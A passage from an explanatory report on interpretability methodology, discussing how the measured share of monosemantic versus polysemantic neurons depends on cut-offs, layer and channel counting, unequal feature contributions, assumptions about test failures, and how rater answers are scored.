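| SwiGLU | 249 | 72% | 41% | 2.5% |

ReLU has the lowest share among active neurons and the highest among all neurons. The share of active neurons is more useful for understanding how the network works, because inactive neurons contribute almost nothing. All these shares may be slightly low, since the researchers did not calculate M for neurons that failed the weight test. The cut-off of 0.5 is much more lenient than Jermyn and colleagues' 0.999, because it allows almost half of a neuron's energy to come from other clusters.

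### Layers, channels and unequal use

Adding neurons can lower the percentage that are monosemantic even when the number of monosemantic neurons rises. Jermyn and colleagues found that wider toy models had more monosemantic neurons, but the share peaked at one neuron per feature. In the model with 1,024 neurons, only half were monosemantic, yet 508 of the 512 features (99%) had a monosemantic neuron. Someone looking for a particular feature would care more about the 99%.

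In convolutional networks, the number of neurons depends on whether a neuron means a whole channel or a single position in its grid. This choice doesn't change the percentage within a layer if every position gets the same label as its channel, but it changes how much each layer contributes to an overall percentage. For example, an early layer might have 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid and a late layer 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. If 20% of the early channels and 50% of the late ones pass, the combined share is 49% of channels but only 30% of positions, because the early layer has twice as many positions.

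The percentage also depends on whether every neuron counts equally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures how much each learned feature contributes to the total activation on an input. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation. The features that contributed most were systematically less interpretable than the rest. If neurons follow the same pattern, counting them equally would overstate how much of a network's activity people can interpret.

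### Bounds on the polysemantic share

The polysemantic share depends on what lies behind both the passes and the failures. Let I be the share of neurons that pass a test for interpretability, u the share of failures that have some cause other than polysemanticity, and f the share of passes that are really polysemantic. Then

polysemantic share = (1 − I)(1 − u) + I × f

The first term counts polysemantic neurons that fail and the second counts those that pass. The lower bound therefore comes from the highest plausible u and the lowest plausible f, and the upper bound from the reverse. With I = 35%, the bounds are:

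| What one is willing to assume | Polysemantic share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% |
| No pass is polysemantic | 0% to 65% |
| Every failure is polysemantic | 65% to 100% |
| At most half of failures have other causes, and at most 20% of passes are polysemantic | 33% to 72% |
| Both u and f are between 10% and 30% | 49% to 69% |

Even the last row, which assumes quite a lot, leaves a range of 20 percentage points. The unknown causes of failure matter more than the false passes here, because there are more failures. At OpenAI's cut-off of 0.8, false passes hardly matter, because fewer than 1% of neurons passed. The polysemantic share is therefore roughly 1 − u, and the pass rate provides almost no information about it.

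Silent neurons can narrow the range of possible percentages. In the layer where 700 of 1,000 neurons never activate on the dataset, at most 30% of all neurons can have shown several meanings. This limit applies only to that dataset, since some of the silent neurons might show several meanings on other text.

Letting raters explain why a neuron fails would also help, but the researchers would still have to decide how to count the answers. The SemanticLens study scored "one" theme as 0, "two" or "three or more" as 1, and no common theme as 0.5. Suppose 40 of 100 neurons show one theme, 30 show two or more, and 30 show none. The average score is 0.45. The share of polysemantic neurons is 30% if those with no theme count as not polysemantic, 43% if they are left out of the total, and 60% if they count as polysemantic.
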